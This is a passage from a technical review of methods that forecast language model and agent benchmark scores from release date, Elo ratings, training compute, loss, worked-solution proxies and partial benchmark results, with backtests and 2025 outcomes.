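ln[y/(1 − y)] = 2.34·MMLU + 2.63·HumanEval + 0.82·ARC + 0.60·TruthfulQA + 0.54·Winogrande + 0.32·HellaSwag − 0.42·GSM8K − 6.37

MMLU tests general knowledge, HumanEval programming and GSM8K school mathematics. For a model that scores 40% on AgentBench, another ten points on HumanEval would raise the prediction to about 46%. HumanEval also has a large weight in predicting AgentBoard scores, which makes sense because agents often act by writing code. The other weights are less stable. A higher GSM8K score slightly lowers the predicted score on AgentBench but strongly raises it on AgentBoard, where GSM8K has a weight of +2.28. These benchmarks are so closely correlated that weight can shift between them with little effect on the predictions. The weights are therefore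 weak evidence about what makes a good agent.

Three held-out results are also very few. When the researchers fitted the AgentBench curve to the weakest 80% of models instead of the weakest 90%, it somewhat underestimated the strong models. The test also split models by strength rather than release date. Several of the weaker models used to predict GPT-4, such as the Llama 2 chat models and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, came out months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so someone forecasting it before then would not have had them.

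### Predictions registered in advance

Ruan and colleagues made some choices after seeing results, such as using three components because three worked best in most of their experiments. To guard against overfitting to the models they had studied, they published the complete formulas for 11 tasks in May 2024 and promised to test them on future models.

By 1 September the researchers had 20 new models from eight families. The formulas remained accurate on the emergent tasks, even for Llama-3.1-405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the largest model in the original set. They also gave reasonable forecasts for GSM8K when the models reasoned in writing before answering. With ordinary prompting, the researchers called the GSM8K predictions "a bit off", though these followed the general trend and were better than predictions from training compute. The published follow-up does not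 report results for new models on AgentBench or AgentBoard, so the agent formulas remain untested on later releases.

Few proxies have passed a test like this one, which properly split the models by date and used formulas fixed in public beforehand. But it covered less than four months, and developers built most of the new models in much the same way as the old ones, so the registered predictions were tested mostly on models of a familiar kind. The collection closed eleven days before OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

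### Forecasting from a release date

Computing this kind of capability score requires running benchmarks on a finished model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast what the best agents would do before anyone had built them, so they added a step that predicts the score.

They compared six methods of predicting a benchmark score. Each started from either a model's release date or its training compute, and predicted the score directly, through PC-1, or through an Elo rating. Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. A model rated d points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. In the data for the agent forecasts, GPT-3.5 Turbo is rated 1106 and o1 is rated 1335, so voters should prefer o1 about 79% of the time.

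The method that the team eventually used has two equations:

Elo = c · date + d

score = σ(e · Elo + f)

They fitted the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the sigmoid to all models, because they expected the relation between capability and benchmark score to be the same at the frontier as elsewhere. The result is a forecast for the best model available from any developer at a given time, not for a particular developer's next model.

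To choose between the methods, Pimpale and colleagues split 38 models from a public leaderboard into four groups by date, then repeatedly used earlier models to predict later models' scores on six of the leaderboard's benchmarks. The table gives the root mean square error for frontier models, which is a measure of the typical prediction error that gives large errors extra weight. An error of 0.10 is ten percentage points.

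| Step in between | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The baseline predicted a benchmark score directly from the date by extending the benchmark's own trend. Predicting Elo from the date, and then the score from Elo, reduced the baseline's error by about a quarter. Using PC-1 instead of Elo reduced it by about a third. The capability scores therefore improved the predictions, at least over short periods. Few of the 38 models were on the frontier, and some test windows lasted only two months.

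The leaderboard data also contained some odd values. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest Elo rating in the set but scored 1% on the hard mathematics problems, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 17%. Qwen's low score is more likely to be because its answers weren't in the format the grader required than because it lacked mathematical ability.

PC-1 performed best in the comparison, but many frontier models lacked the benchmark results needed to calculate it. Nearly all of them had an Elo rating, so the team used Elo, which had performed second best.

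### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues applied the method to three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs from public Python projects for an agent to fix. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, scored so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts.

An agent's score depends on elicitation, which is the effort people put into finding the tools and prompts that make the model perform best. The team ran 17 models through one simple setup with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a 50-message limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified this way, while the best public setup known to use the same model solved 62%. The team therefore made a low-elicitation forecast from their own runs and a high-elicitation forecast that also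 included the best published results. The low and high forecasts for January 2026 were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench. RE-Bench had only a low-elicitation forecast, of 0.73.

The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which scores the forecasts that 421 survey respondents made on the same benchmarks. The table uses the high-elicitation forecasts where they exist. The skill score is 0 for a forecast no better than the no-change baseline and 1 for a perfect forecast.

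| Benchmark | Best score, end of 2024 | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score, end of 2025 | Skill score | Median forecast in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% | 87% | 80.9% | 0.67 | 88% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 82% | 0.66 | 62% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.23 | 1.1 |

All three forecasts beat the no-change baseline, which was easy to do in a year when scores rose this much. The SWE-bench forecast was 6 points too high and the Cybench forecast was 16 points too low. The RE-Bench forecast put agents well below human experts, but agents surpassed them. Part of that error comes from elicitation, because the forecast assumed little of it. The 1.13 is also Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of the seven tasks. Even so, the survey's median was almost exactly right.

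The low-elicitation forecasts of 54% and 55% have no comparable result to check them against. Checking them would require running the same simple setup, with the same limits, on the models of late 2025.

Pimpale and colleagues gave no prediction intervals for the January scores. Instead they gave 95% intervals for the date at which the best agents would reach a fixed mark, which allows only a loose check:

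- For 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the central estimate was March 2026 and the interval ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The best agents had not reached 90% by the end of 2025.
- For 90% on Cybench, it was December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The 82% at the end of 2025 is compatible with this, though it suggests that the central estimate was late.
- For a score of 1 on RE-Bench, it was December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro's score passed that mark about a year before the central estimate.

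None of these outcomes contradicts its interval. But the RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years, which made it very unlikely to miss and too wide for a developer to plan around.

### Which step went wrong

A forecast that predicts Elo from date, and then benchmark score from Elo, can fail at either step. The frontier's Elo may rise faster or slower than the trend, or a model may score higher or lower on the benchmark than the curve predicts for its Elo.

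Backtests by Pimpale and colleagues suggest that predicting benchmark scores from Elo ratings added more error than predicting Elo ratings from dates. The error in the predicted benchmark scores was 0.080 when they used models' actual Elo ratings and 0.095 when they also had to predict the Elo from the date. If the errors from the two steps are independent, their squares add up, which leaves about 0.05 for the step from date to Elo. This estimate is rough because the 0.080 covers all models and the 0.095 covers only those on the frontier.

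The 2026 forecasts support the same conclusion. Agents fell short of the forecast on SWE-bench Verified but beat the forecasts on the other two benchmarks. All three forecasts relied on the same trend in Elo, so an error in that trend alone would have made them all too high or all too low. At least one of the curves used to predict benchmark scores from Elo must therefore have been wrong, whether or not the Elo trend was wrong too.

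Those curves fit loosely even for the models used to calibrate them. GPT-4o mini had an Elo of 1274 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1268, so voters liked them about equally. But in the team's simple setup, GPT-4o mini solved 8% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude solved 27%. Claude also scored three times as high on Cybench and more than twice as high on RE-Bench. People who vote on chat answers reward qualities such as clarity and tone, which do little to help an agent fix a bug. The two capability scores, Elo and PC-1, also agree only moderately, with an R² of 0.74.

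A more exact split would require the Elo ratings of late-2025 models on the 2024 scale. Looking up their ratings would not be enough, because an Elo rating is relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool changes. Pimpale and colleagues recommend reading their forecast Elo as a rating against the models of early 2025.

Elicitation is another source of error. The high-elicitation data came from many teams with different setups, so the fitted curve mixes improvements in models with improvements in the tools around them. On Cybench, the low and high forecasts were only 11 points apart. The team thought this was probably because few people had yet tried hard to get good results on it. The forecast in effect assumed that few people would try hard in the future either.

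Reasoning models may be the most important cause of the forecast errors. Only two of the 17 models in the calibration set, o1-mini and o1, were reasoning models. The team warned that training models to reason at length might invalidate the forecasts, and expected the forecasts to be too low. They were too low for Cybench and RE-Bench, but too high for SWE-bench Verified.

### A benchmark with faulty tests

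Other forecasters also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. The survey's median forecast was 7 points too high. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) acknowledges that *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

Some of the survey's respondents may have started from too high a figure. They argued from the existing record of 72%, which OpenAI had announced for its o3 model. But o3 had five attempts at each problem, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out, and the survey counted only single attempts. Pimpale and colleagues started from a lower figure, 62%, and still forecast too high a score.

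Another possibility is that some problems were impossible to solve. Epoch AI doubted this, because earlier analyses had put the share of faulty problems at 5 to 10%, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gave much stronger evidence of faults.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every one they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features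 that the description never mentioned. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages are shares of the problems that were hard for o3, not of the whole benchmark. The faulty problems make up 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16.4%, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. An agent that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score at most 83.6%. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at 100%, and their forecast of 87% was higher than such an agent could score.

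Agents can still pass some of the faulty tests by drawing on material they saw in training, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models from different developers had memorized from the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, so each had seen at least some of the material in training.

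The faulty tests hold scores down and the memorised solutions push them up. A score of 80.9% is about 405 problems. If all of those were among the 418 that OpenAI did not find faulty, the agent solved about 97% of the sound problems. If 31 were faulty problems that it passed from memory, it solved about 89%. On either figure, 87% was somewhat too low as a forecast of the share of sound problems the best agents would solve. But agents may also have solved some of the sound problems from memory, which would make their real ability lower, so we cannot tell from the published scores whether the forecast was too low or too high.

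An accurate forecast of scores on a faulty benchmark still helps someone who needs to know the published score, such as a company planning its announcements. It is also some evidence that the method can extrapolate a trend. It is much less useful for deciding how far to trust agents with real software. That decision depends on ability, and the relation between ability and score had changed as the remaining problems came to be largely faulty. In such a case, an unexpectedly wrong forecast may be more informative. OpenAI began its audit after the best score had risen by only 6 points in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the problems were at fault.

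OpenAI no longer reports results on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorised solutions. The existing curve for predicting scores from Elo was fitted to SWE-bench Verified, so forecasters would need to run the earlier models on SWE-bench Pro to fit a new one.

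## Training compute and training loss as predictors of task performance

A developer knows how much computing power training will use long before it has a finished model to score. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Training a language model takes about six FLOPs for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Compute alone was a poor predictor of task performance in Ruan and colleagues' tests, but it may better predict the best score that anyone achieves with a given amount of compute.

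### A boundary for the best models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated this best attainable score on six benchmarks. It used existing results for about 5,000 models, many from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models that closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues also evaluated roughly 2,000 more models. Most of the models are variants that other people made by further training a much smaller number of base models to follow instructions or solve problems. The paper counts only the compute used to train the base model, so all variants of a base model have the same compute figure, though their scores often differ widely.

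Ordinary regression would draw a curve through the middle of those scores. Quantile regression draws one that a chosen share of the models fall below, in this case 98%. It does so by changing the penalty for a miss. If r is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty is

ρ(r) = max(0.98·r, −0.02·r)

A model one point above the curve therefore costs 49 times as much as a model one point below it. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 for every model above and adds 0.02 for every model below. The total penalty stops falling when those two amounts balance, which happens when 2% of the models are above the curve. The curve itself is a sigmoid,

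q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute and the other letters are fitted constants. Because β cannot be negative, the boundary never falls as compute rises. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs, it is 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

Using only the best model at each level of compute would be simpler, but the top score tends to rise as more people try, even if methods stay the same, and it is sensitive to outliers. One variant of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best variant of the same base model scored 36%.

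### Where the boundary stayed put and where it moved

Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary on later models by dividing the leaderboard into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the other three covering one quarter each until March 2025. They fitted the curve on each of the first three periods and checked it on the next.

The boundary hardly moved on four benchmarks: BBH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) and MuSR (reasoning over long stories). On these, the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, more new models than intended scored above the old boundary, especially between the first period and the second. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval.

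An error of two percentage points is large for a boundary meant to have 98% of models below it. If 96% of new models are below the boundary, twice as many beat it as intended. If all of them are below it, the boundary may be too high, but the share alone doesn't show by how much. A flat boundary that ignored compute missed the intended share by an average of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. On the penalty ρ, which also reflects the size of each miss, the sigmoid was about 21% better than the flat boundary. Compute therefore helps somewhat in predicting the best attainable score, but much of the boundary's accuracy comes from knowing how well the previous period's best models did.

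The boundary for mathematics probably moved because compute spent on the base model excludes any later training. That further training raises scores a great deal on MATH and IFEval but only a little on the other four benchmarks. As further training methods improved, the same base models could reach higher scores on those two. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on the hardest MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The rise on MMLU-Pro may still be consistent with its stable compute boundary, since a later model of the same size has often trained on more data and so used more compute.

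The models that the team evaluated itself test the boundaries over a longer period, because some came out as late as March 2026 and belong to new families such as Qwen3. The old boundaries were still above the best scores on most tasks. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, among the models with the most compute. However, a boundary that was much too high would also pass this check.

The division by date also only partly separates model generations. Variants of Llama 3 8B, a base model from Meta, appear 167, 113, 156 and 197 times in the four periods, and Mistral 7B also appears in all four. A later period therefore contains many new variants of old base models, which are easier to predict than a new generation. Zhang and colleagues also tested each boundary only at levels of compute that both periods covered, whereas a developer training a larger model than any before it needs a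 forecast outside that range.

The relationship between compute and scores is less stable in other data. On an older version of the leaderboard, the boundaries for GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose sharply from the first period to the second. By the third period, more compute brought little or no gain on any of the leaderboard's six benchmarks except MMLU. Among leading commercial models, scores on the hardest part of GPQA rise with compute, but scores on the hardest MATH problems show no such pattern.

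### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

A developer can avoid some of the differences between laboratories by training a series of small models with its own methods and extrapolating to a large one. Accuracy is hard to extrapolate directly because small models often do no better than guessing on hard tasks, while training loss changes much more smoothly.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and at 50% the loss would be 0.69. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss. For a model with p parameters trained on d tokens, the standard formula is

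L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here ε is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other constants come from fitting the formula to the small models. If the developer divides its compute c in the best way between a larger model and more data, the rest of the loss follows a power law:

L − ε ∝ c^(−ικ/(ι + κ))

If both exponents were 0.3, ten times the compute would reduce the loss above ε by about 29%. The developer then needs a second relation to predict task accuracy from loss.

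Meta used a version of this method to predict the performance of Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters. As Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the team made the forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, as follows:

1. Train small models on the new data, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs.
2. Measure each model's loss on the correct answers to the benchmark, and fit a line relating that loss to compute on a logarithmic scale.
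3. Fit a sigmoid relating the loss on correct answers to accuracy, using both the small models and the older Llama 2 models.
4. Extend the line to the large model's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and use the sigmoid to turn the predicted loss into an accuracy.

The large model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones. Meta's team called the forecast quite accurate and said it was only slightly too low, but gave no figure for the error.

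The Llama 2 models mattered because the small models were too weak to show where accuracy levels off. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs. The step from loss to accuracy therefore had to extrapolate to only about 45 times the compute of the largest model in its fit, whereas the step from compute to loss had to extrapolate to 3,800 times the compute of the largest model in its own.

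Llama 2 models helped to predict the performance of a later generation, although they had different training data and a different tokenizer. The relation they helped to fit was unusually close, because a model that gives more probability to the correct answer will usually pick it. The proxy and the target are therefore nearly the same thing, as with the snow feedback in climate models. The result still covers only one model on one benchmark, which is easy for a model of that size. Llama 3 405B answers well over 90% of the questions correctly, and at that accuracy the sigmoid is so flat that quite a large error in the predicted loss would barely change the predicted accuracy.

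### Tasks that do not follow the curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often task performance follows a simple curve. They used 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had related task performance to loss on general text. The expected curve was y = a·e^(cx) + b, where x is the loss and y is the task score.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved in this smooth and predictable way. On some of the others, performance got worse as the models improved, or rose and then fell. Some results were too noisy or had no trend, and some tasks showed little progress before a sudden jump.

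The 39% is not the success rate of forecasts like Meta's. Gadre and colleagues used loss on general text, which is less directly related to the task than loss on its correct answers. Lourie and colleagues also counted sudden jumps as failures, though a sigmoid can describe a jump if the fit includes models already past it. Even so, the count is a strong reason not to generalise from ARC Challenge to other tasks.

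A smooth curve in one study also does not guarantee a smooth curve in the next. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that three of them showed different trends in the two groups' results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's results rose and fell while the other's followed a smooth curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices, and their methods differed in other ways too. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

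### The effect of training data

Loss also depends on the text it is measured on. To compare models trained on different text, an evaluator has to choose one validation set, which is text kept out of training, and measure every model's loss on it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection.

On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a description, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve of performance against loss when the validation text came from C4. When the validation text was computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at any given loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains more code, so models trained on it can reach a low loss on code without being equally good at English. On CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a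 passage, the RedPajama models looked better with one validation set and worse with the other.

The most thorough test of what changes the relation comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. For each way of building a model, they fitted the curve

L_y = K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

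where L_x is the loss on general text, L_y is the loss on the correct answers to a task, and E_x and E_y are the lowest values that each can reach. They then changed one part of the recipe at a time to see whether the new models fell on the same curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from one collection, The Pile, moved it slightly. Replacing the transformer, the design behind nearly all well-known language models, with Mamba, a very different design, barely moved it. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, usually had a minor effect, and model size and training settings had little or none. One group of models from other researchers did not fit the pattern, possibly because those models shared weights between their first and last layers.

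A new generation of models is usually trained on new data, so a developer has little reason to expect the old relation between general loss and task performance to hold. Meta's method avoided this problem because the team fitted the relation between compute and loss on correct answers using only models trained on the new data, and never used loss on general text to predict the benchmark. The team used older models only in the last step, which predicts accuracy from loss on correct answers.

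Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test that last step. Their Mamba models never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, yet the loss on the correct answers still followed the curve. This result is useful for studying how models learn, but a developer cannot use it alone to predict when the model will start answering correctly.

### How far small experiments can reach

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports a more hopeful result. It argues that small models seemed unreliable as predictors of larger ones mainly because researchers had not properly tuned settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. The team fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each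 size, no usable curve appeared. With 64 combinations the curve was visible but predicted the larger model poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

Small models need this much tuning because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An evaluator who calibrates on badly tuned small models may therefore mistake the effect of poor settings for a change in the underlying relation.

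Even well-tuned experiments support extrapolation only over a limited range. The team repeated the fit on independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because small models provide little information about the irreducible loss ε, which determines the outcome at very large sizes. The same problem arose when the team compared two versions of the transformer that place a stabilising step at different points. With a separate ε for each version, the fitted curves implied that one would eventually overtake the other, but with a shared ε it never did. There was not enough evidence in the data to tell which assumption was right.

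*Small-Scale Experiments* relies on Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding to link loss to task performance, but states it more strongly, saying that loss "fully captures capability" as long as the training data stay fixed. The direct evidence is narrower, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on correct answers, and the paper's own check of accuracy used a few tasks easy enough for very small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* accepts that the link breaks when the data change, and recommends the method for comparing model designs, not datasets.

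### Proxies built from worked solutions

Newer methods replace loss on general text with loss on text that resembles good work on the task. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tried to use a model with a billion parameters to predict larger models' mathematical and scientific reasoning. The small model's own accuracy was useless as a predictor for some tasks. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, its accuracy drifted down with more training while larger models improved.

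The rBridge method has a leading model write out a solution to each problem, then measures the probability the small model assigns to each token of that solution. Tokens to which the leading model assigned higher probability count for more. This weighting is meant to emphasise the steps of the argument over layout, but it improved the predictions only slightly.

The team compared a small model with larger ones at successive stages of training on the same data. The average prediction error on six benchmarks was 1.4 percentage points for a model with 13 billion parameters and 1.5 for one with 32 billion. When the team used the small model's accuracy as the proxy, the error for the 13-billion-parameter model was 3.7 points. But they chose the test stages by cross-validation, so most lay between stages used for fitting.

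In a harder test, they fitted the relation on one training dataset and applied it to models trained on another. The larger model in this test had 7 billion parameters. The last column below adds the no-change forecast, which here is the accuracy on the old data.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, old data (%) | Accuracy, new data (%) | rBridge forecast (%) | Error of rBridge (points) | Error of no-change forecast (points) |
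|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5 | 8.3 | 8.2 | below 0.1 | 2.3 |
| MATH500 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 56.9 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10.2 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4 | 44.6 | 54.3 | 9.7 | 15.9 |

The average error was 2.5 points for rBridge and 5.0 for the no-change forecast, which gives rBridge a skill score of about 0.5. rBridge also predicted the direction of change correctly every time. This is encouraging because changing the data shifts the ordinary relation between loss and task performance. However, the test covered only one such change, and the forecast for CommonsenseQA was still off by nearly ten points.

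rBridge did much worse when Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used it to rank 18 reasoning models from six families. They measured success by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect predicted order and about 0 for one no better than chance. The average correlation over six difficult benchmarks was 0.33 for rBridge and 0.36 for loss on general web text. A proxy that works within one developer's series can evidently fail across developers.

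Patel and colleagues also used worked solutions, but calculated 80 measures from them. Some record how often the expert's next token is among the model's top choices, and others record how uncertain the model is at that point. No single measure was good enough. They fitted a weighted combination of the measures to give the better model in each pair the higher score, and it reached 0.81.

To test it, the team fitted the weights on four benchmarks and a random 60% of the models, then ranked all 18 models on the other two benchmarks, so most of the tested models had also been used in the fit. A model that is strong on four reasoning benchmarks is usually strong on two more, so part of the 0.81 may come from information in the fit about which models were strong. The 0.81 also reflects only how well the weights ranked the models, not how accurately they predicted scores.

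In another experiment, Patel and colleagues used early checkpoints to forecast accuracy later in the same training run, after up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods. But neither they nor Koh and colleagues split their models by date. Koh and colleagues tested larger models trained on the same data or on one other dataset, and Patel and colleagues mixed their 18 models without regard to age. A test by date would be fairly easy for models that anyone can download, because researchers can run the same written solutions through old and new releases.

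## Predicting a new model's full benchmark results from a few of them

Once a model exists, its developer can run a twentieth of a benchmark's questions, or five benchmarks out of forty, and predict the other results from how results were related across earlier models. This can save a lot of money. Qwen3.5's developer reported results on 40 language benchmarks when it released the model, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that further evaluations by users can cost thousands of dollars and take several days.

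Only the predicted part of the results depends on the relation found in earlier models, so the measured part is correct even if the new model resembles none of them. In tests on later models, predictions were typically fairly close, but they were least reliable for models that scored well above those in the calibration set.

### Choosing a few questions from one benchmark

Suppose 30 earlier models have answered all 1,000 questions in a benchmark, and each answer is marked right or wrong. Bowyer and colleagues divide the task of predicting a new model's full score into two stages. The evaluator first chooses a small set of questions, then uses the earlier models' results to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on the whole benchmark from its results on those questions. The new model has to answer only the chosen questions.

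Methods differ mainly in how they choose. Anchor Points groups questions that the same models tended to get right, takes one question from each group and weights it by the size of the group. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR. It starts with the question whose answers reveal most about a model's overall score, then repeatedly adds the question with the highest value of

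g = I(question, overall score) / average of I(question, each question already chosen)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A question that nearly duplicates one already chosen has a large denominator, so mRMR tends not to select it.

For the second stage they use ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. A penalty of some kind is needed because there are often more chosen questions than earlier models. A version that also accounts for pairs of questions did better still, and it improved the predictions from Anchor Points' questions too. The formula may therefore matter more than the choice of questions. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt had reached a similar conclusion in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), where choosing questions at random and then using regression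 beat most of the more elaborate methods.

One use Bowyer and colleagues have in mind is tracking a model through training. Each saved version closely resembles the last, so the earlier relation between partial and full results will probably still hold. Predicting a new flagship model's results is harder because it may differ more from earlier models.

### Why a random sample can do better

When Bowyer and colleagues tested on the strongest 30% of models, nearly all the fitted methods did worse than the plain average score on a random sample of questions. To see how this can happen, suppose no earlier model has solved the hardest 100 of 1,000 questions. Results on those 100 don't show which earlier models are better, so there is no basis for mRMR to select them, and ridge regression cannot learn a weight for them. If a new model solves 60 of them, its true score rises by six percentage points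 that the formula cannot detect.

Anchor Points would probably put the 100 identical columns in one group, choose a single question from it and give that question a tenth of the total weight. The new model would then gain either ten points or none, depending on its answer to that question.

A random sample of 50 questions includes about five of the hard ones and counts them like any others. Its error comes only from the luck of the draw. If p is the true score, n the number of questions in the sample and N the number in the benchmark, the standard error is

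√( [p(1 − p)/n] · [(N − n)/(N − 1)] )

For a model with a true score of 70%, this error is about 6.3 points, regardless of the model's generation. That is large, and halving it takes about 3.5 times as many questions.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt proposed an estimator that uses earlier models but depends less on them. It adapts a statistical technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. Let sᵢ be the new model's result on question i, and let ŝᵢ be a prediction of that result based on earlier models' answers. In its simplest form the estimate is

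(average of ŝᵢ over all N questions) + (average of sᵢ − ŝᵢ over the random sample)

The first part is the forecast from the old relation. The second part is how far that forecast missed on the questions the new model answered. If the forecast is six points too low over the whole benchmark, it will on average be six points too low on the sample as well, so adding that miss to the forecast removes the bias.

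A poor relation therefore makes the AIPW estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The estimate becomes slightly more precise when the relation is good. If the predictions are well scaled and have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual answers, the standard error in the example falls from 6.3 to about 5.5 points. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that AIPW still beat the plain average for models stronger than those used in the fit, though only modestly.

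### Filling in missing benchmark scores

The other form of the method works with scores on whole benchmarks. Here is an invented table with one score missing:

| | Science | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Older model B | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Older model C | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| New model | 70 | 65 | ? |

The older models all score 10 points lower in mathematics than in science, and 10 points higher in mathematics than in coding. The predicted mathematics score for the new model is therefore 60 based on its science score of 70, but 75 based on its coding score of 65. The predictions differ because the new model scores 15 points higher in coding than an older model with the same science score would. Their average is about 68, but the older models provide no evidence about which score better predicts mathematics for a model like this.

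BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's program, does this for a table in which only 23.3% of the cells contain a score. It first converts percentages to the logarithm of the odds, so that a rise from 90 to 95 counts for more than a rise from 50 to 55, and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. Its prediction for a model on a benchmark is then

x̂ = (model's average) + (benchmark's average) − (overall average) + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

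The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. The program fits the u's while holding the v's fixed, then fits the v's while holding the u's fixed, and repeats. The last two terms allow for models that are better at some kinds of task than their average suggests.

When the new model is the newest in the table, nearly everything the program learns about the benchmarks comes from the older models. The new model's known scores determine its average and its u's. One known score is enough to estimate the average roughly, but not to estimate the model's strengths and weaknesses.

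### What a few known scores add

In their test by date, Zeng and Papailiopoulos revealed one, five or ten randomly chosen scores for each of 27 models. The table shows the median error as a percentage of the true score, with the error in points in brackets.

| New model | Older models | Public scores | 1 known | 5 known | 10 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 40 | 22.9% (12.0) | 11.8% (7.2) | 5.1% (3.7) |
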